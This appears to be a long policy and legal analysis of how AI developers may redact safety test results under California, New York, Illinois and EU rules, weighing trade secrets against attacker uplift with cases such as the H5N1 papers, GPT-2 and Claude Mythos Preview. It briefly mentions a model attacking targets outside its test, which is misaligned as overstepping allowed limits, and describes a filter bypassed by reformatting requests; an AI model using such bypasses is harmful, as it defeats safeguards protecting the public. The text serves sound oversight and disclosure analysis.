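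Safety evidence has an uncertain status under trade secret law because courts haven't decided several questions. One is whether the *Monsanto* footnote on harmful side effects applies to the current federal definition of a trade secret. Another is whether a developer's bad score has independent economic value because a competitor could advertise it. A third is how much of a failed experiment a developer may protect as negative know-how when the failure also bears on public safety.

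The hardest case would be a genuine trade secret that the public also needs, such as a training method that people must know to check the developer's claim that its model is safe. *Philip Morris* suggests that a state would need strong evidence of a public benefit before it could force the developer to publish the method. A state could avoid much of that difficulty by requiring the developer to show the method to a regulator in confidence, which would keep it secret from competitors.

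## What disclosure laws let developers redact

A regulator can read a trade secret without ending its secrecy, provided the law requires the developer to hand it over. The European Union mostly takes this approach. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety reports, but these laws let developers redact passages before publishing, and none expressly requires a developer to show the redacted passages to the government.

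### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon.

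Two other states largely copied this law, and the redaction clauses in all three laws are almost identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act's duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after that. Illinois's governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

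The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models. They can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing text from the public version | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Same as California | Same as California | Keeping safeguards and security effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
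| What the developer must disclose about a removal | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for it allows | Same as California | Same as California | Nothing |
| Who has a stated right to the full text | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor, once a year from 2028 | The European AI Office |
| Who can challenge a removal | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, in court | The European Commission, if the removal breaches the AI Act |
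| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

The American lists allow redaction for fewer reasons than developers give for secrecy. They cover the developer's own cybersecurity but not anyone else's. When OpenAI withheld the names of products in which GPT-6 Astra had found unrepaired flaws, it was protecting other companies and their users, so under these laws it would have to justify the redaction on public safety grounds. The lists also omit keeping a test valid, although a developer could reasonably claim unpublished test questions as trade secrets. A promise of confidentiality to a business partner isn't enough by itself. As written, the lists don't cover duties under European privacy law either, because they mention only federal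 and state law.

All three states also require a redaction to be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, but none of them defines the word. A court might read it strictly and reject the removal of a paragraph when removing one word would have been enough, or read it leniently and accept any removal that a sensible company would make.

### One passage under SB 53

Suppose a large developer in California has this passage in the draft of a system card:

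> The biology filter let through 12 of 300 dangerous requests. In nine of the 12, the tester had pasted the request in as a spreadsheet. Engineers retrained the filter on examples produced by a new method, which used a second model and three rounds of sorting. The retrained filter let through 2 of 300. Two members of the safety team advised delaying the release for further tests.

The developer first has to decide whether the law requires the passage. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. The developer could replace all four sentences with "the filter blocked the great majority of dangerous requests", which is true, since the filter blocked 96% of them even before the repair. This would not be a redaction, so the developer would not have to explain it to readers. The main limit is a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic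 risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The shorter statement would probably comply with that rule.

If the developer keeps the passage, it needs a ground for each redaction. No ground fits the failure rate well, because disclosing it wouldn't help a competitor or an attacker much. The developer can redact the word "spreadsheet" for public safety, especially if other filters may have the same weakness. The retraining method could be a trade secret. The developer can't redact the staff's advice to delay just because it is embarrassing.

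The developer then has to decide how much it needs to remove. Hiding the file format is enough to keep others from exploiting the weakness, so on a strict reading of the law, the developer can't black out the whole sentence about the nine failures. It can also hide how engineers produced the new training examples and still publish that retraining reduced the failures to 2 in 300.

Finally, the developer has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away what it is protecting. The published passage might look like this:

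> The biology filter let through 12 of 300 dangerous requests. In 9 of the 12, the tester had ██████ (format of the request, removed for public safety). Engineers retrained the filter ██████ (training method, removed as a trade secret), and it then let through 2 of 300. Two members of the safety team advised delaying the release for further tests.

A less scrupulous developer might black out everything after the first sentence and write "safeguard details, removed for public safety and trade secrets". SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, or whether the developer must say which reason applies to which passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes New York's version of the duty to describe redactions as applying "where possible". That is looser than the statute,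 which lets a developer omit the description only when the reason for the redaction requires it.

SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original text for five years, but it doesn't require the developer to restore the passage once the reason for redacting it no longer applies. The word "spreadsheet" could stay redacted indefinitely, even if every developer repaired its filter within six months.

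### How an official would find out

California's attorney general can sue over a document that doesn't comply with SB 53, but would need a reason to suspect that a particular redaction was improper. Developers must keep the unredacted text, which suggests that legislators expected someone to demand it, presumably in a lawsuit or an investigation.

Employees are the most likely source of a tip. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for giving information to the attorney general or federal authorities, and from using contracts to stop them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection is broader than the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which requires a suspected violation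 of law. An engineer who knew that the developer had blacked out the staff's advice as a "trade secret" could report it as a violation of the act.

Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. New York's final law has none, and legislators also dropped the outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees in New York would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

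### Hattingh's two proposals

In September 2025, Hattingh criticised four bills then before the legislatures of California, New York, Illinois and Michigan for letting developers redact any trade secret, even if the public version became incomprehensible without it. Hattingh also objected that the bills included no procedure for contesting a redaction, so developers' claims would stand by default.

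To fix the first problem, he proposed barring developers from redacting trade secrets when disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them. Developers could still redact such passages to protect public safety or national security. In the filter example, the retraining method would probably stay hidden, because readers can judge the repair by its result. But if a developer claimed that a secret way of filtering the training data made its model safe, and gave no test results to support the claim, it might have to explain the method.

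Hattingh expects the burden on developers to be light. Unless someone contested a redaction, the rule would matter only when the developer itself concluded that the public needed the secret, that no other wording would do, and that no other ground for redaction applied. He also cites precedents in California, whose Public Resources Code already denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania, which can require disclosures about storage tanks that affect public health or the environment even if the disclosures contain trade secrets.

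Developers could object that the rule would burden new safety methods most, because a company that invented a better test might have to reveal it to rivals so that the public could understand the results. The rule could also lead to takings claims. Showing the method only to a regulator would avoid both problems, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment.

Hattingh's second proposal has four steps:

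1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and its reasons for them.
2. The attorney general checks the claims against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects to one, the developer can defend it or suggest another way of disclosing the information.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

Regulators can already challenge trade secret claims about hazardous chemicals and, in several states, about fracking fluids. For hazardous chemicals, members of the public can also petition for a challenge. EPA's record with chemical companies suggests that regulators with similar powers over AI developers would find many redactions to correct.

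The three states that have passed laws adopted neither the proposed public-interest limit on trade-secret redactions nor a procedure like the one Hattingh described. According to Hattingh, every bill except California's would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety framework. The final laws in New York and Illinois do not include that right.

New York could still fix some of this without a new law. The New York State Senate gave the Department of Financial Services office that administers the RAISE Act the power to consider further reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The right to redact applies when a developer publishes a document, so the office could argue that a framework sent to it privately must be unredacted, although a developer might dispute that.

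### The Illinois auditor

Of the three states, only Illinois guarantees that someone outside the company can read the redacted passages. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything published under the act. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The developer may require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

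The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor could find, for example, that a company had no good reason for 3 of its 14 redactions. Hattingh doubted that auditors would judge redactions well under the 2025 bills. Resolving disputed trade-secret claims takes evidence and argument, and a private auditor that the developer chose and that has many other things to check may lack the interest or expertise to do it.

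The developer can then redact the auditor's report in the same way. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* takes "appropriate redactions" to cover trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security. The developer would struggle to justify hiding the number of bad redactions on any of these grounds, but it could black out the auditor's account of what they hid. The officials who might sue would then know about the bad redactions but not how serious they were.

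Officials can request access to the audit report, but the act gives them only the redacted version. Yet the Illinois General Assembly also exempted any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests. It must have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports another way, perhaps during an investigation.

### The price of an unjustified redaction

No state sets a specific fine for an unjustified redaction. The attorney general would probably argue that a document with an unnecessary redaction doesn't comply. Smaller companies must also follow the redaction rule in their transparency reports, but the act fines only large developers.

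The company in the earlier example expects an embarrassing passage to cost it $2 million in sales. If officials catch it hiding the passage, it has to publish the passage and pay a fine. With a $1 million fine, being caught costs $3 million, so hiding the passage saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 67%. A $3 million fine lowers that threshold to 40%. Both thresholds are far above any likely rate of checking, and a leading developer could lose much more than $2 million from an embarrassing passage. Several unjustified redactions in one document might also count as a single violation.

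The EU's fines are much larger. For a company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which would outweigh the $2 million gain even if the chance of being caught were only 0.4%. But the AI Act itself doesn't require developers to publish safety reports, so the Commission would struggle to impose this fine for an overcautious public summary. The fine applies more directly to a developer that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

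### Full reports for Brussels

Under the European code, developers give the AI Office far more than any American state requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's safety rules, a developer that signs must give the Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must also provide a full report on it, redacted only if national security laws require it. The Office can allow the full report to be up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

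The report must contain all test results relevant to the model's major risks, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and give the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering transcripts. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. In the filter example, the Office would expect to receive the failure rate, the results after retraining and a description of the filter's limitations. The retraining method would not be exempt from disclosure just because it was valuable.

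European readers may still see less than Californian ones. The European Commission's code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce major risks, and none for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Developers may remove "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets that could include a result that would hurt sales. They don't have to mark or explain what they remove. A company could therefore comply with the code while making the unmarked omissions that SB 53 discourages, although a developer that sells in both places may publish one document that meets both sets of rules.

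Outside evaluators provide a partial remedy. The code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' reasoning where available. A developer's disclosure policy can't let it block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication would materially increase a major risk. So an evaluator who finds the spreadsheet weakness could usually publish it about six weeks after telling the developer.

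The arrangement also depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They warned that its existing employees were excellent but too few, and were constantly working to meet urgent deadlines.

### After a government has the material

The public usually can't get these reports from the government either. California exempts three kinds of report from its public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports by employees. The legislature justified this by finding that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York exempts the first two kinds, and Illinois exempts all three.

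Each state will publish regular reports that anonymise and combine the details of incidents. California's begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few large developers that readers might easily guess which company had an unusual accident, so officials may leave out a good deal. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing incident reports to other parts of government, while New York only allows its officials to consider those risks.

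In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, except where the 2016 trade-secrets directive permits disclosure, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, but federal agencies receive safety evidence when they test models by agreement with developers. Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside government. For a long time, courts often required companies to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

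The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

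A developer's bad test score is much easier to protect inside a federal agency than in a trade-secrets lawsuit. In a lawsuit, the developer would have to show that the score has value because competitors don't know it. Under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, it may be enough that the score is commercial information, that the company keeps such scores private and that the agency promised to do the same. Requesters can still invoke a 2016 amendment, which allows agencies to withhold a record under most exemptions only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court took this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The court upheld the withholding in that case, and the decision doesn't bind courts in most of the country.

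### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

Governments also withhold test results that they helped produce. When the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first results in May 2024, it referred to the five tested models only by colour. It reported that all five were highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks but not which companies had made them. The institute relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, which may have made it reluctant to embarrass them. By 2026 it was more open, and it named Astra when it published findings about the model's attacks on targets outside the test.

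The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withheld a whole study. In October 2024, it helped run a two-day exercise in which several dozen researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including getting them to leak personal data. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the resulting report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the agency held back this and several other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If their account is right, NIST withheld the report for political reasons, not to protect trade secrets or public safety. The report might have helped other companies test their own systems.

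## How much publishing test results would help an attacker

California, New York and Illinois let a developer redact a passage if necessary to protect public safety. Whether a redaction is necessary depends on how much the passage would help an attacker. One report can contain a model's average score on 200 questions about growing viruses, along with the questions and the model's answers, and some of these would help an attacker far more than others.

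### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether publishing research would help attackers more than defenders. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Highly skilled attackers gain little from a publication because they could work out its contents themselves, and unskilled attackers gain little because they can't apply it. Publication helps attackers between these two groups most, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

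Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a finding about laboratory work. If 900 of them couldn't understand it even with the full text, and 20 could have discovered it alone, publication helps the other 80. A clearer explanation would raise the number it helps, and so would an AI model that could explain the text to beginners.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers considering a risky publication ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often defend such publications by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group in a field could use it.

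Defenders may also learn from a publication, but this helps only if a good defence exists and people can afford to adopt it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet, which is why computer security researchers usually warn the maker and then publish the flaws they find. Publication is less likely to help defenders in biology. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and details of how to make a virus like that could help an attacker without helping anyone prepare. Publication is even less likely to help defenders in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

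Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits ordinary habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Their conclusion is about research in general, though, and safety test results vary in how easily the problems they reveal can be fixed. A hole in a filter resembles a software flaw if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can repair it for every user at once, but the developer can't repair copies that the public has already downloaded. A finding about what a model knows of virology is closer to the HIV case.

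### Ranking the contents of a report

Suppose a developer switches off its model's safety filters, asks it 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and has experts grade the answers. It also tests whether people can get past the filters. The table ranks the possible contents of the developer's report from least to most helpful to an attacker. No published study appears to have measured these differences, so the ranking is based on reasoning and expert advice.

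| Part of the report | What an attacker would learn beyond trying the model | Likely help |
|---|---|---|
| Grading method | Almost nothing, unless it includes the answer key | Very small |
| Overall score | How far to trust the model's answers | Very small |
| List of topics | Which stages of the work experts consider hard or important | Very small if broad, moderate if detailed |
| Result for each topic | Which stages to trust the model with, and where to look for other help | Moderate |
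| Questions | Specific problems to expect, and how to ask about them | Moderate to large |
| Working method for getting past the filters | How to do it without repeated attempts that the developer might notice | Large until the developer repairs the filters |
| Model's answers | Instructions that the filters would normally block, already checked by experts | Large |

The overall score helps an attacker a little. A model's laboratory advice sounds fluent whether or not it is right, so a novice who sees a published score of 90% learns that he can usually rely on it. But he still has to know what to ask and get past the filters. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing accuracy scores and general levels of risk. It also advises evaluators who compare several models not to draw attention to one that is both good at producing harmful information and badly protected.

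Describing a grading method can be just as harmless. The sentence "Two virologists marked each answer against a list of required steps" would not help an attacker, but the list itself would be an answer key and should be treated like the answers.

A sufficiently detailed list of topics is what Bostrom would call an attention hazard. An attacker learns nothing new from the word "virology", but a list of the 11 laboratory stages that experts think most likely to defeat a beginner would give him part of his plan, including stages he might not have known to ask the model about. The Forum would therefore publish the general field, and sometimes the sub-field, but show complete threat models only to trusted experts.

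Good troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment precisely, so an attacker could learn from them what tends to go wrong and put the same questions to the model. The answers are more dangerous because the testers had switched off the filters, so they may contain material that an ordinary user couldn't obtain. The experts' marks also show which answers are correct. An attacker who read both the answers and the marks wouldn't have to defeat the filters or check the advice himself.

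The ranking treats each item separately, and several items from different reports might together reveal more than any one of them.

### The bird flu papers

The best-documented dispute over redacting dangerous results concerns two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The papers described versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

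American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that could only advise, to review the papers. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove the key information others would need to repeat the experiments. The board still wanted them to publish the main conclusion, because scientists had not previously known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. It was thus willing to let potential attackers learn that such a virus was possible, but not how to make one.

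The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in February 2012. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The two teams presented unpublished data and revised their papers, which the board reviewed again in March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

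The majority now thought the papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the mutations they described didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for them in the wild, and that American redactions could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority believed Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. It also doubted the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a new strain quickly enough.

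All 18 voting members had read the full papers, questioned the scientists and received a classified briefing, and they still disagreed about how much Fouchier's paper would help an attacker. A developer's staff, deciding alone and under pressure to release a model, will probably overestimate how much some results would help an attacker and underestimate others.

The board also had a practical reason for changing its mind. Board member Ken Berns said it "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions American and Dutch export rules as one obstacle. According to CTV News, another member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the information presented at the second review was "one-sided" and that the board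 had heard nothing about the state of flu surveillance.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Redacting dangerous details would be easier for AI developers than it was for the flu researchers, because government AI institutes already receive unpublished test results and could also receive the removed passages.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

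In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, describes how the company released the rest in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). During that time, OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms and found "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

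Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before disclosing software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

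The students' success shows that OpenAI's secrecy could hold back capable people for only a few months. But most spammers couldn't have trained GPT-2 themselves, and the students gave them access by publishing their own version. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle the argument either, because we would expect it whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

Another text generator from the same year, Grover, shows how research meant for defence can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it, and they published the code. They also found that an attacker could make Grover's articles harder to detect by running them through the detector first and keeping only those that passed. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. The same reasoning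 applies to a detailed description of the filter that screens biology questions.

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, a model that anyone with a copy could run. A test report is much harder to turn into a tool, so the GPT-2 case is better evidence about the value of delay than about the danger of publishing results. Delay also depends on keeping the withheld material secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

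### What STREAM asks developers to publish

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, mostly covers items near the top of the table, where the hazard is smallest. Under the standard, a developer should report the number of questions, who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed. It should also state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how much the score varied between runs and how well people did on the same test. It should mention any notable disagreement among its staff about what the results mean. For each criterion, a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing.

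Developers must also explain which scores would worry them and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score only means that more testing is needed. Knowing this threshold makes a result of 58% much easier to interpret but gives an attacker almost no useful information.

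McCaslin and colleagues changed or dropped criteria that the experts they consulted flagged as sensitive. The remaining criteria are therefore fairly safe to meet, judging by expert opinion rather than measurement.

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum differ most clearly over elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. STREAM asks for a sufficiently detailed public description of these techniques, while the Forum would share the details only with trusted experts. They differ less over threat models than they seem to. STREAM requires a developer to describe the kind of attacker, the route of attack and the AI ability that would help, but its sample text is general. It describes a small group with a modest budget and no more than an undergraduate science degree, who would struggle with specialised laboratory techniques. A reader can judge from this whether a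 test of such techniques is relevant, but the text contains far less detail than an attack plan would.

STREAM requires an independent party to confirm any hazardous details that a developer withholds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) points out that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes, so this requirement should not be a heavy burden. However, STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could earn full marks.

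### The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found

The case for secrecy is clearer for hacking results, though the secrecy is usually temporary. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explained that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They described many of these without naming the product or giving technical details, which they promised to publish within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

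Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Carlini and colleagues tested how well the model could do this by giving it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to build working attacks succeeded. One of the most elaborate attacks took less than a day to build and cost under $2,000, while such work had previously taken skilled researchers days or weeks.

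These results also affect how dangerous it is to publish other material. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. With access to a model like that, a beginner might be able to use a short technical description that they couldn't have understood five years earlier. Attackers could also use the model to find more flaws without reading about them, which makes secrecy less useful. Developers can't safely assume that their judgments about older generations of models still hold.

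Anthropic (2026) stated on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to software projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The security reason for withholding details therefore still applied to most of the flaws.

Publishing summary figures would not have helped anyone attack a particular product. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post, complained that the model's 244-page system card gave no count of new flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. Anthropic's technical post did include a partial check, in which hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports. The dashboard later showed that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%, although Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to projects without that check.

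### How a hash works

Readers in April couldn't verify most of what Carlini and colleagues claimed, so the team published hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string of letters and digits calculated from a file using a public formula, in this case SHA-3. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

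A developer can use these properties to commit itself to a document that it isn't ready to publish:

1. In April, it writes a full report on a browser flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes only the hash. Readers save a copy.
3. In August, after the browser's maker has fixed the flaw, the developer publishes the file.
4. Any reader can calculate the hash of that file and compare it with the one from April. If they match, the file existed in April and nobody has changed it since.

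The hash doesn't show whether the document is true. A developer could hash a report on an imaginary flaw, and until the developer publishes the file, readers can't even tell whether it contains anything. Carlini and colleagues admit that their own files "could be empty".

A hash proves only that the file existed by the time the hash became public. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its list of hashes comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. A reader who wants proof of the date needs a dated copy of the list from an independent archive.

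Hashes also can't show whether the developer has left anything out. A company with ten bad test results could publish hashes for seven, and nobody would know about the other three. It could also write two contradictory reports, publish both hashes, and later reveal whichever report suited it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from its list, so readers can at least count the files it hasn't revealed. But it may withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because the flaw was already known, and the public then sees only the hash and the date.

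The hash of a short document can reveal its contents. If a developer published the hash of a file containing only "the filter failed in 12 of 300 attempts", a reader who guessed the wording could hash all 301 versions, from 0 failures to 300, and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and revealing the string only when it reveals the result.

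A developer could use the same method for a redacted passage about a broken filter, then publish the passage after repairing the filter. Readers would then know that the developer hadn't rewritten the passage to look better in hindsight.

### Which items to withhold

Developers have good reason to withhold a model's detailed answers about dangerous laboratory work, most of the questions that produced them, and complete threat models. These may have to stay secret for years, whereas unpatched software flaws and working methods for bypassing a filter usually need secrecy only until most users are protected. The evidence gives almost no support for hiding an overall score, the number of questions, a general account of the grading, the comparison with human performance, or how often a filter failed. Both STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum favour publishing scores and human comparisons, even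 though the Forum represents the companies that would have to disclose them.

It is harder to decide whether to publish elicitation techniques, detailed topic lists and results for each topic. Readers need these details to tell a thorough test from a careless one, but they might also save an attacker some time, and nobody seems to know how much. The flu papers and GPT-2 don't settle this, because no one can observe what would have happened if the authors had made the opposite choice about publishing.

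To measure how much a full report would help an attacker, developers could use the method they already use for models. They could give 20 volunteers the redacted report and another 20 the full one. Both groups would use the same model to plan a harmless task that requires similar skills. If the second group did no better, the redactions would be hard to justify on safety grounds, at least for the kind of people who took part. Forty volunteers might be too few to detect a small effect, and developers would have to repeat the study as models improved.

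## Whether harmless disclosures add up to a harmful one

A developer can judge every item in a report harmless and still give away a secret, because readers may combine the items with each other or with facts from elsewhere. American intelligence agencies have cited this "mosaic effect" for decades to withhold information that looks trivial, and a developer could cite it to withhold almost any test result.

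### The intelligence cases

*Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., contains a classic statement of the argument. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War claimed that the National Security Agency had intercepted their international calls and telegrams without a warrant. The government refused to confirm or deny this. The plaintiffs replied that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods.

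The judges called this argument naive. A foreign embassy might have telephoned one plaintiff and sent telegrams to another. If the NSA admitted to intercepting only the second plaintiff's messages, the embassy would learn that its telegrams were being intercepted but its telephone calls might not be. The judges wrote that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. They upheld the government's refusal, which ended the claims about interception because the plaintiffs had no other way to prove that it had happened.

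In 1985, the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the Freedom of Information Act in *CIA v. Sims*. The requesters wanted to know who had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research into brainwashing. The Court let the agency withhold the names of the researchers and their institutions. A university's name is hardly a secret, but someone who knew the field could often use it to work out who had done the research. The Court deferred to the CIA's director because he, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture." It added that even explaining a refusal might inform a foreign intelligence service.

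The argument became more common after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes how the D.C. Circuit accepted it as grounds for withholding information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, another appeals court let the government close such detainees' immigration hearings to the public. The court reasoned that terrorists could use evidence presented at a hearing to avoid detection, and could infer from missing evidence what investigators had not yet found. If both the presence and the absence of evidence are dangerous, it is hard to see how any such hearing could safely be open.

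### Pozen's objection

As Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory*, nobody disputes that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. People disagree about using this as a reason to withhold them.

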